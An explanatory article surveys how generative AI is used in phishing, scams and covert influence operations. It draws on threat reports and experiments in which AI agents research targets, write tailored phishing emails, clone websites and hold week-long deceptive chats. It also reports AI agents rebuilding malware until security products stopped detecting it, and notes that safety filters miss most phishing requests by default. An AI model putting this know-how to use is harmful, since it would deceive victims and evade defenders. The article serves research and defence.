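# AI in Social Engineering and Influence Operations

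## What social engineering, influence operations and cognitive confrontation mean

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or money. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or deceiving the audience. Swindlers wrote false letters and governments ran false newspapers long before computers existed. Generative AI, meaning programs that create text, images, audio and video on request, makes the material for such deceptions cheap to produce.

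Arguments about how much AI-generated deception matters often fail to separate four questions: whether a model can produce the deception, whether it reaches people, whether it changes what they do or think, and what stops it. The answers can differ sharply for the same campaign. For example, a flawless fake news story may have no readers, while a clumsy message may reach an employee tired enough to obey it.

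### The tools

Developers make a language model by training a program to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then training it further to follow instructions. The model can write a letter, hold a conversation or keep up an invented character in most major languages. A voice clone is artificial speech in a particular person's voice, which software generates from recordings of that person. Voice clones and text from language models are both synthetic content, the general name for text, images, audio or video from a generative model. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a Russian espionage group that had built AI workflows that registered web domains, set up the servers, sent fraudulent emails and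 watched for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor does with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. We learn little from knowing that a criminal used a model unless we also know what they would have managed without it.

### Deceiving one person

Phishing, the most common form of social engineering, uses a fraudulent message to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or send a payment. Spear phishing is aimed at one chosen target, and vishing is phishing by voice call. Some phishing messages don't ask for a secret. The Russian group in Anthropic's report mainly abused the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services, so even someone who never types a password into an unfamiliar page could let the attacker in.

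Nearly all of these approaches rest on a pretext, a false story that makes the request seem normal. Someone trying to get a password may do better by posing as a colleague with a broken phone and a meeting in ten minutes than by asking as a stranger. The pretext has to explain who is asking, why they are asking this recipient, and often why the usual procedure can't be followed. Tailoring, or fitting the message or conversation to facts about the recipient, makes the story easier to believe because a stranger would not be expected to know those facts.

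An attacker who deceives an ordinary user can take that person's money or mailbox. Deceiving an administrator, meaning anyone with power over other people's accounts or systems, can expose those accounts and systems too. Administrators in this sense include help-desk workers who reset passwords and volunteers who maintain software that thousands of companies install.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

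Not all influence is deceptive, and three words that people often use interchangeably need separate tests.

Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them to weigh those reasons. A message counts as persuasion if it would not have swayed a careful listener had its reasons been bad. Advertising, sermons and election speeches can all meet this test, at least in part.

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, but a workable test is whether the influence would weaken if the target saw how it worked. For example, a caller might raise a real deadline late on a Friday so that nobody has time to check the request. Everything the caller says may be true, but the method still depends on the target not noticing why the call came when it did.

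Deception is the attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. An honest mistake is therefore not deception, however much damage it does. The false belief can be about the subject under discussion, or about who is speaking, who is paying, or how many people agree.

One attempt can meet more than one of these tests. A phishing message usually deceives people about who sent it and manipulates them by rushing them. A political chatbot might persuade people on tax policy and deceive them about who runs it. When a language model writes the words, the test for deception applies to the person who set it to work, so there is no need to settle whether a model believes anything.

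### Influence operations, disinformation and propaganda

Disinformation is false or misleading content that its source spreads in order to deceive. Propaganda is systematic, one-sided communication on behalf of a cause or a government; it may be accurate and may openly name its sponsor. An influence operation can use either, but it doesn't need to make false statements about the world. Anthropic gives the example of an actor who opens a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and uses them all to push one political view for a week. The posts might contain only opinion, but they deceive readers by making it seem that a hundred citizens hold that view.

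A persona is an invented identity with its own name, history and style. The people who run personas need not share the views they publish. The operators of one network, which Anthropic traced to a French digital advertising agency, had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences.

AI companies' definitions of influence operations affect which customers they ban. In May 2024, OpenAI defined covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate public opinion or sway political outcomes while hiding the true identity or intentions of the people responsible. Anthropic's definition covers attempts to manipulate the "information environment", which includes political, civic and other public debate. The people responsible must intend "to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what others perceive, believe or do. It adds that the actors typically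 conceal the activity's origin, sponsorship or coordination.

The largest difference is that OpenAI's definition requires concealment, while Anthropic's says only that it is "typically" present. A government channel that broadcasts a forged document under its own logo therefore falls within Anthropic's definition. It falls within OpenAI's only if hidden intentions are enough, which is debatable because a government channel's intentions are seldom much of a secret. Anthropic's definition also covers attempts to influence behaviour without seeking a particular political result, such as a campaign to frighten members of a diaspora into silence. Because it mentions coordination, it also covers real people who post under their real names from a script they do not disclose, a case that OpenAI's wording leaves doubtful.

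OpenAI's definition is broader in one respect because it includes hidden attempts to sway a political outcome even when no one tampers with public discourse. Someone who secretly tries to sway a single legislator through private messages could meet it. Under Anthropic's wording, an investigator would first have to show that private correspondence belongs to the "information environment". This difference affects only marginal cases, though. Most of what the two companies expose resembles a network of fake citizens run by an undisclosed client, which satisfies both definitions.

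### Cognitive confrontation and cognitive warfare

Governments use broader terms. "Cognitive confrontation" is a term from Chinese policy discussion for contests between states over what populations perceive and believe. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published by TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, includes the idea, although the official English text uses "cognitive warfare".

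TC260 lists two cognitive risks. The first is that AI services will collect information on users, analyse their preferences and habits, and feed them tailored material that worsens "information cocoons", the Chinese counterpart of filter bubbles. The second is the use of AI to launch cognitive warfare. The committee includes in this category fake news, images, audio and video; the spread of terrorist and extremist content; interference in other countries' internal affairs; threats to their sovereignty; and social media bots that gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power". The document lists phishing emails and social engineering separately, among the uses of AI for cyberattacks. Like most Western companies, TC260 therefore treats deceiving one person and deceiving the public as different risks.

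TC260 briefly outlines remedies, calling for technical means to identify untruthful outputs and for regulation of those outputs according to law. It also calls for strict measures against systems that profile a user's identity, preferences and "personal mindset", and for research on testing AI-generated content.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, a year after version 1.0. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China, it kept the overall structure of version 1.0 and added five grades of risk. It also added a category for wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy demand. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thinks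 the new category goes beyond familiar safety topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three broad classes of risk and puts AI agents first among the risks of application.

The framework is non-binding guidance, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would. Standards on labelling AI-generated content have already taken effect. Sheehan and Singer also observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. This affects how to interpret the remedy for "untruthful" outputs, because the Chinese state ultimately decides what is untruthful.

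Chinese academics use "cognitive warfare" to describe something any country may wage. Jia and Wang (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), argue that generating content quickly and cheaply makes many kinds of international actors more effective at cognitive warfare. They say AI also removes a limit that human writers imposed, so messages can evolve quickly and pollute the information supply for a long time. They expect deeper division between states and a greater risk of conflict.

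NATO's "cognitive warfare" is a closely related concept. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future military concepts, describes it as activity, coordinated with a state's other instruments of power, that influences, protects or disrupts the thinking of individuals, groups or populations to gain an advantage over an adversary. Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal identify it as an "exploratory concept" in the title of their analysis, which appears in the collection *Disinformation countermeasures and artificial intelligence* (2025). Not every publication with NATO in the publisher's name represents NATO's views. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), on AI-powered disinformation, carries a notice that it does not represent the alliance's opinions or policies.

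Neither the Chinese nor the NATO definition requires deception, but they differ in emphasis. China's TC260 mostly lists kinds of harmful content and the damage they may do to order and sovereignty. NATO's planners start from the effect on thinking and include protecting their own side, so under their definition the alliance might itself conduct cognitive warfare.

The main objection to such terms rests on that omission. If cognitive warfare means anything that changes a population's attitudes to a rival's advantage, it includes a foreign minister's signed newspaper article or a persuasive documentary. The same military term then covers both open argument and covert attack. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum on constitutional law, mocked the habit of seeing Russian involvement in nearly every upheaval in a Western society, including Trump's election and the Brexit vote. People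 who attribute a vote to an enemy operation stop crediting the voters with reasons of their own.

The objection is also practical. Lahmann, Custers and Scott, legal scholars at Leiden University, examine how proposals to counter cognitive warfare with AI systems would affect fundamental rights. A system that looks for attacks on public opinion has to read what the public writes. If lawful persuasion counts as an attack, it is hard to say where the monitoring should stop.

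Defenders of the broad terms reasonably point out that states combine true stories, false ones, stolen documents and economic pressure in a single campaign, and that an analyst who looks only for false statements will miss the overall plan. The broad terms may be useful for describing a rivalry between states, but they are poor grounds for removing an account or punishing a speaker. For those decisions, it is better to ask the narrower question of whether someone hid the source or deceived the audience, because outsiders can check the answer.

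### Three hard cases

The following cases are invented, and each sits close to a boundary.

A state broadcaster might use a language model to write and translate bulletins that carry its own name and its government's. The bulletins may be propaganda, but they are not an influence operation as long as the staff believe what they publish, because nobody has hidden the source or lied. Using AI changes the volume and perhaps the quality of the bulletins, but not their classification. If the editors knowingly add an invented massacre, the bulletin becomes disinformation and the broadcaster meets Anthropic's definition, but it is doubtful that OpenAI's applies, because the broadcaster is open about its identity. If the editors pass the same copy to a local radio station that presents it as its own reporting, both definitions apply, even if every fact is correct. The broadest reading of cognitive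 warfare does not distinguish between these three cases, which is a good reason not to use it here.

*A campaign chatbot discusses a referendum with voters. Everything it tells them is true, but it does not disclose that an industry group pays for it.* Judged by its content alone, this is persuasion, but an influence operation can consist entirely of true statements. The hidden sponsor matters because a voter who knew about it would ask which facts were missing. The chatbot fits OpenAI's wording easily, because its sponsor seeks a political outcome and conceals its identity. It also fits Anthropic's phrase "covertly influence", although a lawyer for the industry group could dispute that truthful answers "manipulate" anything. The case that the chatbot also deceives voters is weaker if it only omits its funding than if its page calls it an independent voter guide.

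Suppose someone poses as a journalist online, befriends a government official, and discusses the official's work with them over some months. The persona is a deception from the first message, and journalism is a useful pretext because journalists routinely ask questions. If the operator wants a confidential document or access to the official's email, this is social engineering. If the operator wants to plant a false story through the official, or draw out a remark for publication, the friendship is part of an influence operation. It can be both, and the operator may not decide until late. The border between the two also comes up in real cases. Anthropic found operators inventing biographies for fake reporters, and in another case cloning a real activist's account to hold live conversations with that person's contacts inside Iran.

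### One target or a public

Social engineering and influence operations share methods, but social engineering needs one person to act once to succeed, while an influence operation needs many people to notice and believe its message.

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee of a company has a 1 percent chance of acting on a fraudulent message, and that the employees decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* employees acts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for a hundred recipients and about 95 percent for three hundred. The attacker can fail with nearly everyone and still get in, and if the one who acts is an administrator, that may give the attacker access to the whole company. Sending more messages, or more convincing ones, directly raises the attacker's chance of success.

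A covert article could, for example, be visible to a million people. If one in a hundred opens it, one in twenty of those readers believes it, and one in ten of the believers votes differently as a result, the article changes fifty votes. Each step reduces the operator's effect. A second article would not double the result, because it would compete for the attention of much the same readers, and a shortage of text was never the main constraint in politics. Researchers therefore grade influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts, for instance on the six-category Breakout Scale. The success of a fraud against a company is easier to establish because the company has lost money.

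The time involved usually differs as well. Deceiving one person may take months of friendly messages, but it still depends on that person's decision to send the file or approve the payment. Effects on the public are slower and harder to date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) distinguishes between misuse and crime, risks to information integrity, and risks to "social cognition". It treats crime and damaged information as acute pressures now, and the effects on social cognition as building up over time.

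The defences differ for the same reason. A fraud depends on someone taking a particular action, so an organisation can guard that action. For example, a rule that a second employee must confirm every large payment by calling a known number can stop a thief whose voice clone has completely convinced the first employee. There is no comparable check on what citizens come to believe, and few people in a free country would want the government to create one.

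## Fraudulent messages written for one person

An attacker who needs only one employee to act can send everyone the same message, but messages written for each recipient work better. Somebody used to have to research every target, so spear phishing made sense mainly against people with a great deal to lose. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but plays a part in 66 percent of data breaches. The estimate comes from Barracuda, which sells email security, but older experiments also suggest that personalization is effective. In one experiment, cited in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), facts from the targets' social networks raised the success rate from 16 to 72 percent.

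Tailoring a message to its target almost certainly helps a fraudster. It is less clear how well language models tailor messages, and whether doing so for a few cents makes ordinary people worth targeting.

### The stages of an attack

The attacker collects public facts about the target, chooses a pretext that fits them, writes the message, builds a fake web page to receive the password or payment, and studies the responses to improve the next attempt.

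In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built an AI agent that searched the web, usually read between two and five sources, and wrote a profile of the target's projects, interests and colleagues. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of the people in their trial and described the wrong person in 4 percent of cases. Participants had already told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easy to find. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 employees of a German university, so their program had no information for tailoring messages to almost half the staff. They had left out sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, which are harder to search automatically.

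A model needs little information about a person to write a personalized fraudulent email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues studied public Instagram posts from 200 accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts per person provided most of the information a model could use. The emails typically contained only one or two real facts about the target, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented the other names and details.

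The next step is to choose a pretext. Czybik and colleagues gave a model a set of invented senders, such as conference organisers and training providers, and had it pick the one most likely to write to each person. A university employee might get an invitation to a seminar in their own field.

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for phishing emails, but this does little to stop the emails from being written. Heiding and colleagues observe that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused every such text would also refuse ordinary invitations. Filters that screen requests can do better with a description of what to look for. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three safety filters on 1,750 malicious requests. With default settings, the filters caught 0, 12 and 19 percent of the requests. After the researchers added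 a description of the signs of a spear-phishing request, the filters caught between 84 and 96 percent. Czybik and colleagues ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer, and an attacker who does the same does not have to install a filter.

Building a fake web page takes programming. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, gave 40 coding agents a picture of a real website and asked each to copy it, using five differently worded requests. Several agents based on Claude, Gemini and GPT models produced a page that ran every time, while those based on Llama and Nova models never did. Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, refused on safety grounds. The GPT-5 models copied the site much more closely than the others, as measured by a crude pixel-by-pixel comparison. Many failures occurred because models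 could not use the programming software properly, a weakness that developers are trying to fix for commercial reasons.

The last stage, learning from responses, has the least evidence. Heiding and colleagues' tool recorded who clicked, and they say it can use the results to revise its messages. In the trial, however, people wrote the instructions, and the sample was too small to show whether such revision would help.

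AI has clearly made the research and writing stages cheap. When two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent about 23 minutes researching each one and another 10 writing the email. The tool did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues put their cost at three cents per email, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues spent less than one cent on writing from posts they had already collected. The message still has to pass the recipient's spam filter, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues think delivery is now the attacker's main difficulty.

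### Trials that counted clicks

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a five-dollar gift card or a donation, and randomly divided them into four groups. The control group received an ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs accepted it. The second group received an email written by human experts, and the third received emails that the tool had researched, written and sent on its own. The fourth group also received the tool's emails, but a person could correct its work before they were sent. In the control group, 12 percent clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for the experts' email, 54 percent for the automated emails and 56 percent for the corrected ones.

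The trial does not prove that AI matches human experts at phishing, though many people have taken it as proof. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent. The experts also wrote only one email, an offer of a research collaboration, that had to suit everyone in their group, while the tool wrote a new email for each person. In addition, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email. Of the people who received those copies, 72 percent clicked, which implies a rate of about 38 percent for the other 13.

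The gap between 12 and 54 percent is too large to be due to chance, but it combines the effects of tailoring and better writing. About 40 percent of the people who explained their reaction to an AI email said the personal details made them trust it, compared with none in the control group. All the rates may also be high because the participants had signed up to receive targeted emails, so they had some reason to expect a relevant message from a stranger.

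Knowing the real purpose in advance would have put participants on their guard, so the researchers described the messages as targeted marketing and did not mention that they would record clicks. A university ethics board approved this deception. Every link led to a harmless survey, and participants were told everything afterwards. The researchers have kept the tool's code and its final instructions private.

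A year earlier, human experts still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people by some of the same researchers, up to 44 percent clicked on emails by GPT-4 and up to 79 percent on emails that people wrote using established persuasion techniques. Heiding and colleagues attribute the change to better models, but the two experiments used different pretexts, so it is hard to say how much the models contributed.

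Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger experiment as part of a phishing drill the university's security office was already planning. The office told staff beforehand that a drill was coming and asked them to delete suspicious messages. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice on recognising phishing. The researchers read every email before it went out, removed four with unsuitable content, and analysed clicks only in aggregate.

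Among people who received an email tailored by a language model, 10.0 percent clicked, compared with 3.7 percent for generic emails written by a model and 4.1 percent for generic emails written by a person. The researchers conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate, but everyone who received a tailored email had public information linked to their address, while most people who received generic emails did not. Employees with and without such information may differ in their jobs and in how they handle email. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, and 3.3 to 7.6 percent clicked, depending on the subgroup and the message. The click rate for tailored emails is closer to double than triple the average for those subgroups.

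About 6 percent of the people with the most public information clicked on a tailored email, compared with 12 to 13 percent of those with less. The researchers found that the model followed its sources less closely when it had a lot of material, so it may have blurred the details that would have made the message convincing. These people may also have learned to ignore unsolicited invitations because they get so many.

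A human again wrote the most successful emails, by a clear margin. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 employees, using the same sources as the model, and two minutes writing to each one. Of the recipients, 24.2 percent clicked. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2024 because the human and the models both wrote individual messages. But the models were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, and much stronger ones are available.

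*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, gives three reasons to think the true effect is larger: the models were weak, staff had advance warning, and they had already received security training. But the experiment also made the effect look larger in one way, because the university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, which would block some of a real attacker's messages.

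### Studies that asked for ratings

Researchers can't easily send strangers deceptive messages about their hobbies or colleagues, so some ask people to judge such messages instead.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated 17,916 emails from the Instagram posts and sent none of them to the account holders. Instead, they recruited 70 American volunteers. Half read a small selection of the AI emails, and the other half read real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also read ordinary office emails. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the AI emails 2.75, lower than the 3.11 it gave the office emails. The second group rated the real phishing emails 4.44.

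The control makes the AI emails look better than they would against phishing in general. The real phishing came from a database of reported emails, so someone had already found those messages suspicious. The office emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's business correspondence can look odd without its context. The raters also could not tell whether the personal details were true, whereas the real target would know. The ratings do show that readers can no longer identify these messages by clumsy wording.

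*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) examined how much detail about the recipient helps a phishing email. The participants, 180 working adults in the United States, supplied their names, jobs and duties, the first name of a colleague and a description of a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant at four levels of detail. The lowest level named only the workplace, and each higher level added facts, up to the colleague and the project. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

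Across 1,436 ratings, the average convincingness score rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level of detail to 64.3 at the highest. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9 to 43.0 percent. Adding only the person's name and job title made no clear difference. Among those who would not have opened the link, the share who said they would report the message fell from 37 to 28 percent as the detail increased, and more said they would just delete it. If real employees behave the same way, security teams would also get less warning of a tailored attack.

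Personal details could also make a message less convincing. About a third of the comments on them were negative, usually because something was wrong or vague. For example, one message told a participant to bring lesson plans, which their job did not involve. Other participants said a real request like the one they received would have come by phone or through the company's chat program. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the errors came from what the model added. An attacker working from web searches would start with less reliable facts and probably make more mistakes.

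Francia and colleagues chose a survey for ethical reasons, because sending emails that named real coworkers and projects to workplaces could have harmed people who had never agreed to take part. The 43 percent is almost no guide to how often people would click at work, since the participants were looking for phishing and saw no genuine messages among the fakes. The study is still useful for comparing one level of detail with another.

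### What a click leaves out

Even a real click is only an early step towards a loss. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment at a university in which researchers sent 684 emails that were written by a model and seemed to come from inside the organisation. Recipients opened 452 of the emails, 87 people clicked, and 35 entered data on the page that followed. So about 5 percent of the emails obtained data, and 60 percent of the people who clicked entered none.

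The attacker then has to use the data. A password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. Malloy and Tegawende point out that a click often fails to compromise a system because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. An attacker who gets into an account may find nothing to steal, or the bank may stop the payment. None of the experiments continued to this stage, so none measured a loss.

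Click rates can also understate the danger. Some frauds need no link, because the target only has to reply or change the account number on an invoice. Even a low click rate may be serious if one of the few people who click is an administrator. Click rates are most useful for comparing messages sent to similar people under the same conditions, and multiplying one by the number of inboxes in a country does not give an estimate of victims.

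### When an attack pays

The case for expecting much more spear phishing is economic. Let p be the chance that an attack on one target succeeds, v the gain if it does, and c the cost per target. An attack pays when p × v exceeds c, so the smallest gain worth pursuing is c ÷ p. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers who want money attack when p × v exceeds c.
2. AI cuts c by a large factor.
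3. AI does not reduce p by a similar factor, and nothing else does either.
4. There are many people from whom an attacker could collect sums too small to have justified the old cost.

If all four hold, many people who were unprofitable to target become profitable. Suppose p is 2 percent. At a cost of $10 per target, a fraudster must gain more than $500 from each success to make a profit. At $0.05, a gain of more than $2.50 is enough. An attempt on someone with $100 to lose brings in $2 on average, so the fraudster loses $8 at the old cost and makes $1.95 at the new one.

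The first premise describes criminal gangs fairly well, but not spies. Even among gangs, one with limited time will prefer the most profitable targets to others that would also make a profit.

The second is well supported, but the saving depends on how much the fraudster's time is worth. In a later version of *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate that an automated email costs five cents, with four for the model and one for replacing web domains that spam filters have blocked. Doing the same work by hand takes about 34 minutes, which is worth nearly $20 at average American wages but only about $1.30 at the world average of $2.25 an hour that they use. AI therefore cuts the cost almost 400-fold for a fraudster on the average American wage and about 25-fold for one on the world average.

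People who doubt the third premise expect p to fall as the public grows warier and filters improve. There are some signs of this. Generic emails at Czybik and colleagues' university drew clicks from 5 to 7 percent of staff in 2024 and about 4 percent in the later experiment, though holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the drop. Language models can also help detect phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is far too small to show how often it would raise them in an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

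To cancel the saving, p would have to fall enormously. The table gives the smallest worthwhile gain for three values of p. The last value is 0.055 percent, which is 2 percent reduced by a filter that stops 97.25 percent of the messages.

| Chance of success (p) | Cost of $10 per target | Cost of $0.05 per target |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 | $2.50 |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | $25 |
| 0.055% | about $18,200 | about $91 |

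Even with the filter, a five-cent attack is profitable at smaller gains than a ten-dollar attack was without it. The filter is still well worth having, because it stops most of the harm and protects everyone whose potential loss is under $91. But p would have to fall 200-fold, from 2 percent to 0.01 percent, to raise the threshold back to $500.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Cheaper emails don't replace the work of turning a stolen password into money, such as moving funds through other people's accounts before the bank reverses the payment. If that work costs k for each success, the attacker needs a gain larger than k + c ÷ p. If k is $100, the smallest worthwhile gain falls from $600 to $102.50, and even cheaper emails can't bring it below $100. A gang may also have a limit on how many thefts it can process. If it can handle 50 a month and 2 percent of emails succeed, 2,500 emails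 are enough to reach that limit, and the gang then gains more from choosing richer victims than from sending more emails.

Heiding and colleagues split the chance of success into the chance of a click and the chance, which they call q, that a click leads to revenue. They found no credible estimate of q for crime, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, with 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 percent as the low, medium and high values. They assume a gain of $136 per victim. With the medium value and American wages, phishing by a human expert yields $31 an hour less than an ordinary job, while automated phishing yields $66 an hour more. They estimate that developing the tool costs $16,120. An attacker on the world average wage would recover that cost after 2,832 targets with the high value of q, 9,878 with the medium one and 45,860 with the low one.

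These results depend heavily on the 54 percent click rate from the small trial. At the German university's 10 percent rate, the tool needs about 69,000 targets to break even with the medium value of q, and it loses money on every email with the low value. Heiding and colleagues add that they left out the time needed to turn a click into revenue, and that large profits may last only until people adapt. But their development cost assumes 260 hours of skilled work. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download frameworks that automate much of a cyberattack, so later attackers may pay far less to get started.

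The cost argument is therefore a good reason to expect more tailored phishing, including of people who would once have received only generic messages, but a much weaker reason to expect losses to grow at the same rate.

### GTG-20006

An espionage service cares less about money and may consider a single mailbox worth months of work. Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for the Russian group that used AI workflows to run its phishing. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

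The group's operation went through most of the stages described above. It used AI to gather information from public sources, build lists of targets, and set up and run the phishing. Its main method was device code phishing, in which the target approves a sign-in on the provider's genuine page without realising that this gives the attacker's device access to the account. The group also imitated government sites and other organisations.

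Anthropic found that the group had planned to attack, scouted or attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks, and the group was particularly interested in makers of military drones. It used its platform for stealing cloud email to take mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the stolen guest data to choose further targets, so it did not rely only on public information to tailor its messages.

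People supervised the workflows, but AI agents did much of the routine adjustment without them. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The agents were learning from responses in practice, although the responses came from security software and not from the people who read the emails.

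Anthropic does not report how many messages the group sent or how many people fell for them, so the case cannot show whether AI made the phishing more persuasive. Russian espionage groups were breaking into government mailboxes long before they had language models. The advantage Anthropic describes is mainly speed. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified an attacker's tools, because people had to build new ones by hand. This group had automated much of that work.

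## Long deceptive conversations with users

A phishing email has to succeed in a single reading. In a long conversation, the deceiver can answer doubts as they come up, mention things the target said days earlier, and delay the request until refusing would feel like letting down a friend.

*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviews 50 studies of romance scams, in which a fraudster feigns love to get money. Building trust can take months, sometimes years. The first request is often small, such as help with a plane ticket, because someone who has agreed once is more likely to agree to a larger sum. If the victim hesitates, the scammer may go back to courtship and try again with another story. The 83 real conversations analysed in *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) average about 638 messages.

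OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring an emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). A phishing email may fit all three into four lines, but in a romance scam the zing alone can last for weeks. Until recently, a person had to write all of it.

### The work a model can replace

Criminal syndicates have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to an estimate by UN investigators that Squire (2026) cites in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which the scammer builds a romantic or platonic relationship with the victim and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors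 of such compounds, and five victims.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff looked for targets and chatted with them until they trusted the persona. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. The figure covers only that division, but insiders consistently described the same handover. The chatting was repetitive. Workers followed playbooks, pasted scripted lines and asked early about the target's job, family and investments. They soon dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts, because they could use the time on better targets. A syndicate that uses a cheap AI model for the chatting has less reason to drop these people.

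Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards. All of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. None described a system that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

A rough calculation suggests that the cost of writing the messages is now a small obstacle. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that imitated one man in text chats. Each reply cost 3.9 cents, mostly because the model had to read a large selection of his old messages every time. At that price, a scammer's half of a 638-message conversation would cost about $12. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan cite an estimate that nearly 59,000 Americans lost $697.3 million to romance scammers in 2024, or about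 $11,800 each. That average loss would cover the text of roughly 950 conversations of that length, though not the cost of finding targets or laundering the money. A trafficked worker with dozens of simultaneous chats may still cost less per message, but a scam compound must also pay for food, lodging and protection from the local authorities, and police can raid it.

### A week of texting with a person and a machine

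Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do this work well. They recruited volunteers from a university community and nearby networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

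Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. The human partners had six hours of training. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly to summarise earlier days, so it could refer back to them. Other software made its typing look human and restarted conversations that had lapsed.

Participants then rated both partners on standard questionnaires. The AI scored higher on overall trust, by a margin that chance alone would produce in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments. It also scored clearly higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. It scored higher on perceived reliability and a measure of online trust too, but chance could plausibly explain those differences.

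On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46 percent), and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and some participants may have had more use for the AI's productivity app than for the human's puzzle game.

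The experiment has other limitations. The human partners were university staff who chatted with participants as part of their jobs, while a scam worker may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, so it may have won more trust partly because it talked more. A scammer using a model would also have this advantage, since the model is always available to chat. But the participants had agreed to talk every day, so the experiment cannot show how many strangers would have answered the first message. Installing a free app also does not show that someone would hand over their savings.

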